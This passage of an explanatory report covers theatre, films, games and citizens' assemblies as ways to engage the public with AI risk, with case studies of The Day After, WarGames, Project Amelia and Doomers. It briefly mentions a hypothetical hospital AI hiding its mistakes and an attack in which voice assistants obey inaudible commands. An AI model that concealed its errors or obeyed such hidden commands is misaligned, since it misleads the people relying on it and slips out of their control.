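# Theatre, ritual, simulation and citizens' assemblies as ways to engage the public with AI risk

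## What the formats are and how their effects are judged

Public engagement with AI risk is the attempt to get people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) to take in, discuss and judge the harm AI may cause. Much of it takes the form of articles, books and interviews. Campaigners, artists, researchers and public bodies have also tried methods that require more of people than reading or listening: plays, communal ceremonies, role-playing games, live demonstrations of what an AI system can do, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens spend days working out advice for a government. Most of these methods predate concern about AI. Some of the better measurements of their effects come from other subjects, such as nuclear war, and these are often the best available guide to what an AI event might do.

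### What AI risk covers, and why it is hard to picture

AI risk is the chance that AI causes serious harm. It includes fraud and accidents that happen today, and the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) sorted the harms that could strike whole societies into seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The researchers asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 scenarios from these classes. Both groups rated the existential scenarios as much less likely than the economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging.

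Someone who loses savings to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice can say what happened, when, and how much money they lost. Existential scenarios, by contrast, have no precedent, so even specialists cannot settle their disagreements by pointing to a past case. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts disagreed about the statement that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided), 15% agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term.

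There is no agreed date either. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that predictions from members of the Swedish public varied widely, and that older respondents tended to expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, sooner than younger ones did. There is also no visible victim for reporters to interview, because the harm would fall on everyone or on people not yet born.

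### What people already think

Many Americans already worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about it in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC polling centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

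In the September poll in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were also very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared this result with five random-sample US surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five.

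Poll results still depend a good deal on wording. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked people to rate particular dangers, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for the hacking of secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 33% who see a "high risk" of extinction can be consistent with the 73% who are "concerned" about survival, because people can think extinction improbable and still worry about it when so much is at stake. Gruetzemacher's team had found roughly that pattern two years earlier.

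Much of this concern is about how people use AI and how it affects them, rather than about runaway machines. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). A year earlier, Pew Research Center had asked the 57% of Americans who rated the risks of AI to society as high to explain why in their own words (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 2025). The most common reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), while 17% cited doubts about people's ability to control AI. Both polls covered only Americans. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

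A play or game that leaves an American audience worried about AI has mostly reproduced a worry they already had. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% already supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if development slowed as a result, so no event could raise that figure by more than 14 points. Many people seem to lack a sense that their worry can lead to anything. When the Associated Press asked about AI, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take over the motorway, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A format has to add something to that worry. It could give people a concrete picture of how the harm would come about, a considered view on questions that a general worry leaves open, such as which harms to tackle first and who should pay, or a way to get their view to somebody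 with power.

### Psychological distance

The case for the concrete picture rests on psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from oneself. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists its four dimensions as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. The concept is part of construal level theory, according to which people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* gives the example of someone who thinks of a conference a year ahead as a chance to learn about new research, but the day before thinks about ironing their trousers.

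Polling on AI and work shows a similar distance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

Many organisers of plays and games hope that a concrete experience will make a risk feel closer, and that people who feel it is close will think and act differently. The evidence that feeling closer has this effect is thin. Most of it concerns climate change, where researchers often recommend reducing psychological distance although there is little evidence that this works on its own, as Miller and Rice (2025) observe in *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reviews earlier studies and helps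 to explain why the idea stays popular. When surveys measure felt distance and willingness to act at the same time, people who feel closer to the consequences are consistently more willing to act. Experiments that change the distance and then look for an effect give mixed results, though the German experiment in the same paper found one for low-cost actions. The link in the surveys may partly run the other way, since people who already care about the climate have more reason to see the effects of climate change around them.

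The theory supports weaker claims than its users often assume. *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023) retested the basic link between distance and abstraction and found that it held for the future, the direction that matters for AI risk, but was largely absent for the past. And on one reading that Miller and Rice discuss, closeness should change what guides people's decisions rather than make them more willing to act. They follow their own general attitudes when a matter is distant and the expectations of the people around them when it is near. If that holds for AI, an event that makes the risk feel close would leave participants more open to the prevailing mood in the room, whether or not that mood favours action.

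*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between feeling that a consequence is close and changing one's mind about what to do. Its randomised experiments made distant policy risks feel closer.

### Experiential and deliberative formats

In an experiential format, people watch, enact or live through a scenario instead of only hearing about it. A play works through narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, during which audiences tend to argue back less. A ceremony also brings people together with others who take the risk seriously. In a tabletop exercise, which is a facilitated role-play, participants act as the decision-makers in a crisis. A live demonstration uses a real AI system instead of an imagined one. These formats are mainly meant to make the risk concrete. Often they are also meant to help officials prepare, because mishandling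 a simulated emergency can show them practical gaps, such as a missing telephone number.

In a deliberative format, people receive balanced information, discuss it in groups and form a judgement. They usually do this in a mini-public, a small group that organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. In a citizens' assembly, the members meet over several days and agree on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, they answer a survey before and after their discussions and need not agree on anything. A comparison group usually answers the survey too.

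What counts as success depends on a format's purpose. A citizens' assembly may have worked well even if its members leave less alarmed than they arrived, provided the information they received was fair. A playwright who set out to warn people would consider the same result a failure. The formats also have different weaknesses. A vivid scenario can make one possible future seem more likely than the evidence warrants because it is easy to imagine, while a balanced briefing can leave the subject as abstract as before.

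Four outcomes matter for both kinds of event. Participants may come to feel that the risk is close to them. They may change their opinions about how likely the harm is or what to do about it. The change, or the discussion the event started, may last. Finally, a law, a budget or an official rule may follow.

An event can achieve only the first of these. Suppose a theatre puts on a play in which the AI system that runs the local hospital begins to hide its mistakes. Two hundred people see it, and most say afterwards that for the first time they could imagine this happening to their own mother. Nearly all of them favoured strict rules for medical AI before the play and still do. By spring hardly anyone mentions it. The hospital's board, which could rewrite the contract with the AI supplier, never hears about the play.

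### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest measurement is a pre/post survey, in which the same people answer the same questions before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a survey at a public event on AI at Harvard University, where the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Little besides the event could change the answers over a single evening, but many other things could over several months. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. A theatre that surveyed its audience in those two months might well have recorded an eleven-point rise even if its play had no effect.

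To estimate how much of a change an event caused, researchers compare attendees with a control group of similar people who did not attend but answer the same questions at the same times. The estimated effect is the change among attendees minus the change in the control group. If a theatre audience's answers moved by 15 points and the control group's by 11, the play's estimated effect is four points.

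This method works only if the groups being compared are similar to begin with. People who buy a ticket to a play about AI differ from their neighbours in interests, education and politics, and probably in ways that nobody thought to ask about. Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who attends, so that the groups differ only by accident, and larger groups tend to differ less. A theatre with more applicants than seats can do this easily by drawing lots for the tickets and surveying both the people who get one and those who don't.

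Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average participant above about 58% of the control group, and an effect of 0.5 SD puts them above about 69%.

Self-selection distorts results when those who take part differ from those who do not. The distortion may remain even when seats are allocated by lottery, because everybody who entered wanted to come. The result then holds only for people who want to see plays about AI. Roser gives an example from polling of how large the distortion can be. In a poll that anyone could sign up for, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Expert surveys have the problem too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 AI researchers,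 offering a $50 gift card, and 120 consented to take part. Mini-publics reduce the distortion by choosing people by lot, but they do not remove it, since people who are invited can decline.

Participants may also give answers they think will please the organisers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent a free evening with friendly campaigners, and hands the questionnaire back to one of them, knows which answer the campaigners would like. Anonymous forms and surveys run by an outside body help, but a pre/post survey alone cannot show whether participants were persuaded or just being polite.

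A well-chosen control group can partly address the risk that participants guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In their first experiment, on cuts to science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned 1,007 adults to three groups. One group wrote a story with an AI system about how the cuts would affect their own lives. Another read a ready-made story designed to encourage support for science, which made the researchers' hopes about as easy to guess. The third used the same writing system for an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity, in case the pleasure of writing with a machine explained any effect. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from picking out the most flattering result afterwards.

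To learn whether a change lasts, researchers have to question participants again after weeks or months. This delayed follow-up is expensive and reintroduces self-selection, because the people who still answer emails about a play six months later are likely to be those it impressed most. The control group needs a follow-up as well, so that researchers don't mistake a general shift in public opinion for a lasting effect.

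Establishing whether an event influenced policy requires documentary evidence, which questionnaires cannot replace. The documents need to show what officials had already planned before the event, whether they refer to it, and whether the final text contains anything that came only from the participants. A law passed three months after an assembly may be largely a result of it, or a ministry may have drafted the law before the assembly met.

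## The Day After: a televised nuclear war, 1983

On 20 November 1983 the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film of about two hours in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and the surrounding countryside. The film was meant to engage a whole nation with the risk of nuclear war, much as a play or game about AI is meant to engage a roomful of people with AI risk. Social scientists studied its effects dozens of times.

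### The film and the events around it

Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who conceived the film, wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people rather than to a president in a bunker. As Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, viewers first get to know a doctor, a farming family busy with a daughter's wedding, and the airmen at a nearby base. After the missiles land, the government asks farmers to scrape the irradiated soil off their fields and start planting again. Squatters kill the bride's father. In the last scene the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him. The film-makers worked without the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

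Most Americans already expected a nuclear war to be horrific, but they pictured it vaguely until the film showed it in detail. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) describes an earlier telephone survey in which people's images of such a war had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. They spoke of utter destruction and of nobody being left, and they said more about material damage than about human suffering.

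About 100 million of the roughly 234 million Americans watched *The Day After*, and 62% of the television sets in use that night were tuned to it, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023). ABC followed the film with a live discussion programme, *Viewpoint*. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, gave the government's response. Then a panel including the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated nuclear policy. The studio audience, some of whom had taken notes during the film, asked questions for the last half-hour.

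Schools and campaigners had prepared as well. Education Week (1983) reported that ABC was distributing an eight-page viewers' guide and that one group was sending teachers discussion questions, from how the film had made pupils feel to what they thought of arms policy. The movement for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, saw a chance to recruit. Its local groups received kits for organising viewing parties, with sample discussion questions. More than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where part of the film is set. Conservatives attacked the film before seeing it, which brought it more news coverage.

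Many people feared the film would cause panic. Psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and volunteers staffed telephone lines for distressed viewers. Overpeck found that the lines received few calls, though some viewers were badly upset.

### What the surveys found

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports the quickest of the studies. Interviewers telephoned people across the United States on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, and views of how likely or severe a nuclear war would be did not change. The one significant change favoured President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the film seemed to criticise. The share of people who declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to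 58%.

By that evening, the country had been arguing about the film for weeks. A survey this quick would miss any effect the argument had on people, because that effect would have come before the first interviewer rang.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one as lower, had less wish to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, and the researchers concluded that the publicity had contributed to its impact.

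That is plausible, but other news could also have affected people's answers. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva in protest at new American missiles in Europe (notes to Reagan's *Diary Entry* for that day, 1983). Anyone who answered a second questionnaire after that had a new reason to be gloomy. When viewers and non-viewers change together, a survey cannot separate the effect of the controversy over a film from the effect of other news that week.

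The best evidence that watching the film itself had an effect comes from a study of 370 undergraduates, *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984). The students completed the same questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and ten days after it, without being told its purpose. To guard against demand effects, they were asked whether they had seen the film only after they had completed the second questionnaire. Only those who had watched became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, and their attitudes to arms control did not change. The students chose whether to watch, so the study was not a true experiment, but it is much better evidence than a survey of viewers alone.

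Nelson and Slem also suggest why the film did not shift views on policy. Attitudes to arms control went together with beliefs about Soviet intentions and whether nuclear superiority mattered, and a film about burnt farms in Kansas does not address those beliefs. Someone who dreads the bomb could conclude either that both sides should have fewer or that America needs enough to deter the Soviet Union. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families, one for disarmament and one against. Each came away more certain of its existing view.

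Fiske's review covers more than a dozen studies, which used national, local and classroom samples and questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast. None found an effect on views about nuclear policy. As with AI safety standards today, support for a mutual freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favoured one. This cannot fully explain the result, because views on defence spending did not change either.

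People's picture of a nuclear war did change. In a 1985 study that Fiske covers, the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman found that people became more pessimistic about things like shelter, medical care and food supplies after an attack. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry about nuclear war more than before. People who read about the film or discussed it also tended to think more about nuclear war.

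Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast of *The Day After* and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern, but did not change how important they thought nuclear war was when asked to compare it with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad.

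None of this lasted long, as far as anyone measured. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, tested the mood of 37 people just before and just after they watched. Average scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire rose from about 41 to 55, and depression and hostility rose as well. Three days later the scores were roughly back to where they had started, but only 19 of the 37 returned the last form, and the other 18 may have felt worse or lost interest. *The Day After* raised men's anxiety by 11 points, while a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised it by 14 in an older experiment. The researchers suggested that an accident with a saw may have seemed more relevant to everyday life than nuclear war. The groups are too different for a proper comparison, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a bigger catastrophe always makes a more frightening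 film.

Longer studies found that people stayed more worried for at least a couple of weeks, and that the subject faded from their minds after several weeks, according to Fiske. Six months later, *The New York Times* talked to some high-school students. One said the film had something to do with a plan to vote on the nuclear issue that autumn. Another called it a flop and said his friends had soon tired of discussing it.

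### Did the film change Ronald Reagan's mind?

A film that doesn't change the public's policy views might still affect policy if it reaches a leader. According to the popular account, *The Day After* depressed Reagan, turned him away from confrontation, and so helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987.

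In *The Day After*, Craig (2023), who has written a book about the film, counts it among several events of autumn 1983 that together changed Reagan's rhetoric. Reagan asked to see the film a month before the public did, and by early 1984 he had dropped the language of the "evil empire" for that of a peacemaker. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer also dates a turn in Reagan's policy to these months, and attributes it to a growing fear that confrontation could end in nuclear war. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* explains that others think Reagan remained a hard-liner and simply accepted the concessions Gorbachev later offered.

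Reagan's diary supports the story less than its admirers suppose. He watched a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 10 October, and his *Diary Entry* for that day (1983) says that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The entry does not say that he changed his mind about nuclear policy, though retellings sometimes add this. He concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy.

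Five weeks later, in his *Diary Entry* for 18 November (1983), Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and said the administration would "take it over" as an argument for continuing its existing policy. Shultz made that argument to ABC's viewers, telling them that the unacceptability of nuclear war had been the basis of American policy for decades. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* interprets the two diary entries as support for the claim in its title.

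But the November entry also shows Reagan softening. He and Shultz had talked about bringing together a few experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them none was coming. On the same day he had a briefing on America's plan for nuclear war, which he found "most sobering". Craig quotes him as remarking that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film in several ways. The film may well have coloured how he took the briefing, but he had asked for it in October 1981, two years before he saw the film.

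Reagan's actions changed more slowly than his speeches. The new missiles went to Europe as planned, the Soviets left the talks, and more than a year passed before the two sides negotiated again. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on his foreign policy.

Other events could also account for a change of heart in Reagan. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November NATO ran a command exercise called Able Archer 83, which the Soviet military came close to mistaking for preparations for a real attack. *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's official history, Foreign Relations of the United States, adds that Soviet propaganda was encouraging a "war scare" over the missiles at the time. The treaty came four years later and has even more possible explanations. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that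 conventional wisdom credits the American arms build-up, and that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied being overawed by it. Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985. The film probably affected Reagan's mood and may have helped make him more cautious, but nothing in this record shows that the treaty depended on it.

### WarGames and the computer security directive

*WarGames*, another film from 1983, has a better claim to have influenced policy. In it, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw the film in June 1983. At a meeting soon afterwards, he recounted the plot to defence officials, some of whom were trying not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President,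 the problem is much worse than you think."

On 17 September 1984 the White House issued National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It warned that government communications and computer systems were highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access. In *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan calls this the first time that a president or a White House directive had discussed what later came to be called cyber warfare. The directive put the National Security Agency, America's largest and most secretive intelligence agency, in charge of securing the country's computer networks. Many people thought that went too far, but Kaplan writes that the commotion was short-lived.

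This account includes the steps missing from the INF story. The president asked a specific question because of the film, a named official investigated it, and a policy on the same subject followed within about fifteen months. The directive might still have been issued without *WarGames*. MIT Technology Review (2016), summarising Kaplan's book, traces concern about the security of networked computers back to 1967. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), apparently a draft of the directive, has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of the film's release. They may have written it quickly or already had much of the material.

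*WarGames* also raised a factual question the president could not answer, about a weakness his staff could investigate and try to fix, whereas *The Day After* showed that nuclear war would be terrible. Two days after the broadcast he said publicly that "it didn't say anything we didn't already know".

### Does fear without a remedy breed fatalism?

Some critics of *The Day After* objected that it frightened people without giving them anything to do. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained before the broadcast that it would leave many viewers feeling hopeless and did not address how to prevent a war. He had a political motive, but psychologists take this worry seriously.

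A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. According to Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, an influential theory from 1992, people who meet such a message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious enough, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think so, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they try to deal with their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. On this theory, making a threat more vivid without making a remedy more credible can be counterproductive.

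The decline in political confidence that Schofield and Pavelchak measured looks like the start of that process. Three years before their full paper appeared, Fiske had concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense that they could do anything about war and peace. The timing of the surveys may explain part of the disagreement, since Adams, who also asked about this, took his first measurement after weeks of publicity. But even in Schofield and Pavelchak's data, the predicted retreat did not follow. After the broadcast, people were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially those who had watched it.

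Steyaert (1985) tested the objection in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicting that the film would reduce viewers' intention to help stop nuclear war. Steyaert questioned 63 students before and after they saw it, along with 316 who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, which is hard to explain and does little to support the prediction.

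Research on fear appeals in general is more encouraging to campaigners than the objection suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 SD, which would put the average recipient above about 61% of the comparison group. Effects were larger for messages that also included actions people could take. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, much of this research concerns health, where a frightened person can do something direct, such as book a vaccination. No individual can do anything comparable about a nuclear arsenal or about how a company trains its next AI model.

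So the fatalism objection is too strong as a prediction that frightened people will give up, but it is right about what separates people who act from people who merely worry. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other Americans less in their opinions than in how often they thought about nuclear war and how firmly they believed that citizens acting together could prevent it. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* likewise found that people's intentions to act depended directly on denial and on their sense of power over political events. *The Day After* got people thinking about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but it did nothing to strengthen their belief that citizens could prevent it.

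One anti-nuclear campaign group acquired the telephone number 800-NUCLEAR and wanted to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. Viewers called another anti-nuclear number they saw on television, mainly to ask for information rather than to volunteer.

### The film as a model for AI campaigners

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, used *The Day After* as a precedent in their 2023 talk about AI, *The A.I. Dilemma*. They showed part of ABC's panel discussion and proposed a similar televised national debate about AI, with the heads of the leading companies and safety experts. RAND, an American research organisation, has run "Day After AGI" exercises, but these are role-plays about a crisis, not broadcasts.

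Harris and Raskin chose to copy the panel discussion, the part of the evening that the research covers least. The surveys compared people who had seen the film with people who had not, or everyone before with everyone after, and none of the surveys described here isolated the panel's effect. Discussion may matter, since people who had talked or read about the film thought more about nuclear war. But people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to talk about it. Miller and Quarles found a similar pattern in Knoxville, where watching the film was associated with discussing nuclear issues because of who had chosen to watch.

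## Theatre: Project Amelia, Doomers and AI: Save Our Souls

At *Project Amelia*, an immersive play that ran in Pittsburgh from September to November 2019, 50 to 60 people a night walked around inside the story and helped decide how it ended. *The Day After* had a television audience of 100 million, who sat at home and watched a war happen to other people. No theatre can reach that many, so a play has to affect each person more. A play should also be easier to study than a broadcast, because everyone is in one building and a researcher can give them questionnaires before and after the show, though the makers of plays about AI have rarely arranged this.

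### An evening at Project Amelia

The technologist Michael Skirpan wrote Project Amelia. Bricolage, a Pittsburgh theatre company, produced it with Probable Models, a technology ethics firm, in a former railway terminal. The play takes place at Aura, a fictional technology giant of the near future, on the night the company unveils an AI assistant called Amelia. An actress played Amelia as a humanoid robot.

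The fiction started before visitors left home. Aura's "marketing director" sent ticket holders an online questionnaire, and the producers used the answers to give each person a role, such as board member or journalist. Visitors could also link their social media accounts so that the actors and exhibits could use their real posts. At the door they put away their own phones and received one that ran the evening's private chat network, along with a wristband with a radio tag that identified them to the exhibits.

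Visitors then toured Aura's laboratories, and the tour differed by role. Board members met the chief executive, while journalists heard about the company's successes. The show presented nearly a dozen installations as new products. One projected quotations from visitors' recent posts onto a large screen without names. Visitors could admit to a quotation by walking to the middle of the room and pressing a button in front of everybody. Another installation guessed people's age, mood, attractiveness and sense of responsibility from their faces, often badly.

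The whole audience then gathered for the launch. Halfway through, a former employee named Felicia interrupted it and accused Aura of experimenting on its users' mental health without their consent. While the executives tried to limit the damage, an actor planted in the audience as a hacker played strange sounds to Amelia. The robot became confused and could no longer read situations or emotions as it had a few minutes earlier. The trick imitates a real attack in which a voice assistant obeys commands that people cannot hear.

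After this the visitors split up. Some spent half an hour with Felicia, piecing together what the company had done. The board members met the chief executive in private and decided how hard to go after her. Two visitors a night were invited to join a group of hackers and left to find passwords and pick a lock. Their choices determined which of seven endings the cast performed.

Glenn Ricci, who directs immersive theatre in Baltimore and reviewed the show for No Proscenium, began the evening cautiously. Then another visitor gave one of the characters some information, and the character's story seemed to change course. By the end, Ricci had joined three storylines besides the original one, and the audience had stopped the launch.

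### Experiential futures

*Project Amelia* is based on an approach called experiential futures. Forecasters usually describe a possible future in a report, but practitioners of this approach build a small piece of it, fill it with believable objects and characters, and let visitors spend time there. They want to bridge the gap between what people see every day and what they might live through as somebody else, somewhere else or at a later date. These are three of the four dimensions of psychological distance. The linked accounts addressed the fourth, likelihood, because the machine really was using visitors' data when it displayed their old posts to a roomful of strangers.

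Skirpan had tried the approach in 2016 with a smaller show called *Quantified Self*. *More than a show* (Skirpan, Cameron and Yeh, 2018) describes it as a combination of design fiction, which presents invented products as if they were real, and user enactments, in which people act out life with a new technology while designers watch how they respond. The field has since grown enough to hold its own symposia. The subtitle of one symposium's record, the University of Bristol's *Tomorrow is within us* (2026), mentions risks as well as possibilities.

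One risk is that visitors can reach only the futures that somebody has written for them. Ricci and three friends found plenty of reasons to shut Aura down, but no way within the story to get the technology developed more responsibly. They enjoyed winning, but Ricci then wondered whether exposing one unethical company would halt a technology. A story that offers only a choice between stopping a product and releasing it gives visitors no practice with the options in between, such as testing it before release or restricting what data it may use.

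Amelia's body may also have misdirected people's anger. Some of Ricci's fellow visitors hurled abuse at the robot, and Ricci doubted that they got as angry with Siri or Facebook for doing similar things. An actress in a robot costume makes AI easy to picture, but most of the AI people encounter has no human form.

### What the researchers could measure

A team from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh studied the audience to find out whether living through a fictional privacy crisis would push people to protect themselves before they had a real one. They planned to collect data automatically from the phones and wristbands, and to conduct surveys and interviews.

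Much of this went wrong: the Wi-Fi was unreliable and the phones were cheap. The audience had also spent the evening inside an invented company that was misusing their data, and the researchers had to convince them that a request to use their data for research was genuine. Only a small fraction answered detailed questions about their privacy intentions and behaviour. Skirpan and colleagues had got a much better response with *Quantified Self*, where 179 of the 240 people at its six performances filled in a survey.

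The answers that the team did collect suggested that *Project Amelia* motivated people to protect their privacy more than it taught them how. Most visitors had not learned specific methods. Some left determined to manage the information about them online, and one had found a play an easier way to raise the subject with family and friends than bringing it up directly. A few weeks later, the researchers asked some visitors what they had done about privacy since. One had accepted a free smart speaker, despite having always found such devices creepy. The show had also brought up the ways technology makes life easier, and this visitor decided that the convenience was worth some loss of privacy.

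That visitor looks more like a success than a failure by the standards of a deliberative format, because they had thought about a trade-off and could explain their decision. But this is a single anecdote, and a privacy campaigner would count the same visitor as a failure.

A case study of the production, also titled *Project Amelia*, is more positive. Most people who chose to answer a survey after the show reported a significant increase in their understanding of privacy and technology ethics, their concern about them and their desire to act. But these respondents were estimating their own change in retrospect, when they knew what the show was for, and visitors who were unmoved by it had little reason to fill in a form. The case study also reports that many found the discussion with the cast afterwards the most powerful part of the evening. The researchers introduced nightly discussions halfway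 through the run, after which more people took part in the research. They did not report whether visitors who stayed to talk changed more than those who went home, so the effect of the discussion is as hard to isolate here as it was for ABC's panel.

Even the size of the audience is uncertain. The research team reported an eight-week run with six performances a week and typically 50 to 60 people at each, or 2,400 to 2,880 visitors in total. According to the case study, the run lasted 12 weeks and reached more than 5,000 people, but six performances a week with 60 people at each would total only 4,320 over that period. Extra performances might explain some of the gap, since companies also booked the show privately as a training exercise. There is no record of what those companies did differently afterwards.

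### Doomers: a boardroom crisis as drama

*Project Amelia* was mostly about privacy and corporate misconduct. Plays about more advanced AI followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The Plays About the End of the World*, Weiss (2025) counted three plays running in New York at once about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Matthew Gasda's *Doomers* was the closest of the three to the AI industry.

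The play draws on a real crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors objected, Altman returned within days, and almost all the board members lost their seats. Gasda imagines the first night of such a crisis at a fictional company called MindMesh.

In the first act the dismissed chief executive, Seth, is shut in a room with his closest colleagues, deciding what to do. Seth believes that nothing can stop AI and mocks the others' unease. One executive takes his side, while the company's chief ethics officer and a lawyer oppose him. The second act moves to another room, where the board members are just as unsure what to do. Gasda took more liberties in this act, according to *Sam Altman’s brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic* (Kulp, 2025). The board includes a character based on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer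 who is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone but who never sat on OpenAI's board. There is also a venture capitalist who thinks AI is only good for pornography, and a 25-year-old founder on magic mushrooms.

Nobody in Gasda's play solves anything. AFP's *New play takes on OpenAI drama and AI's existential questions* (2025) quotes him as saying this was intentional, because "there's no rational way of really grappling with the consequences of this". He held readings with people who worked in AI to get the dialogue right. He also used AI for background questions and characters' names, and Anthropic's Claude wrote a speech near the end in which the MindMesh chatbot describes itself through an allegory.

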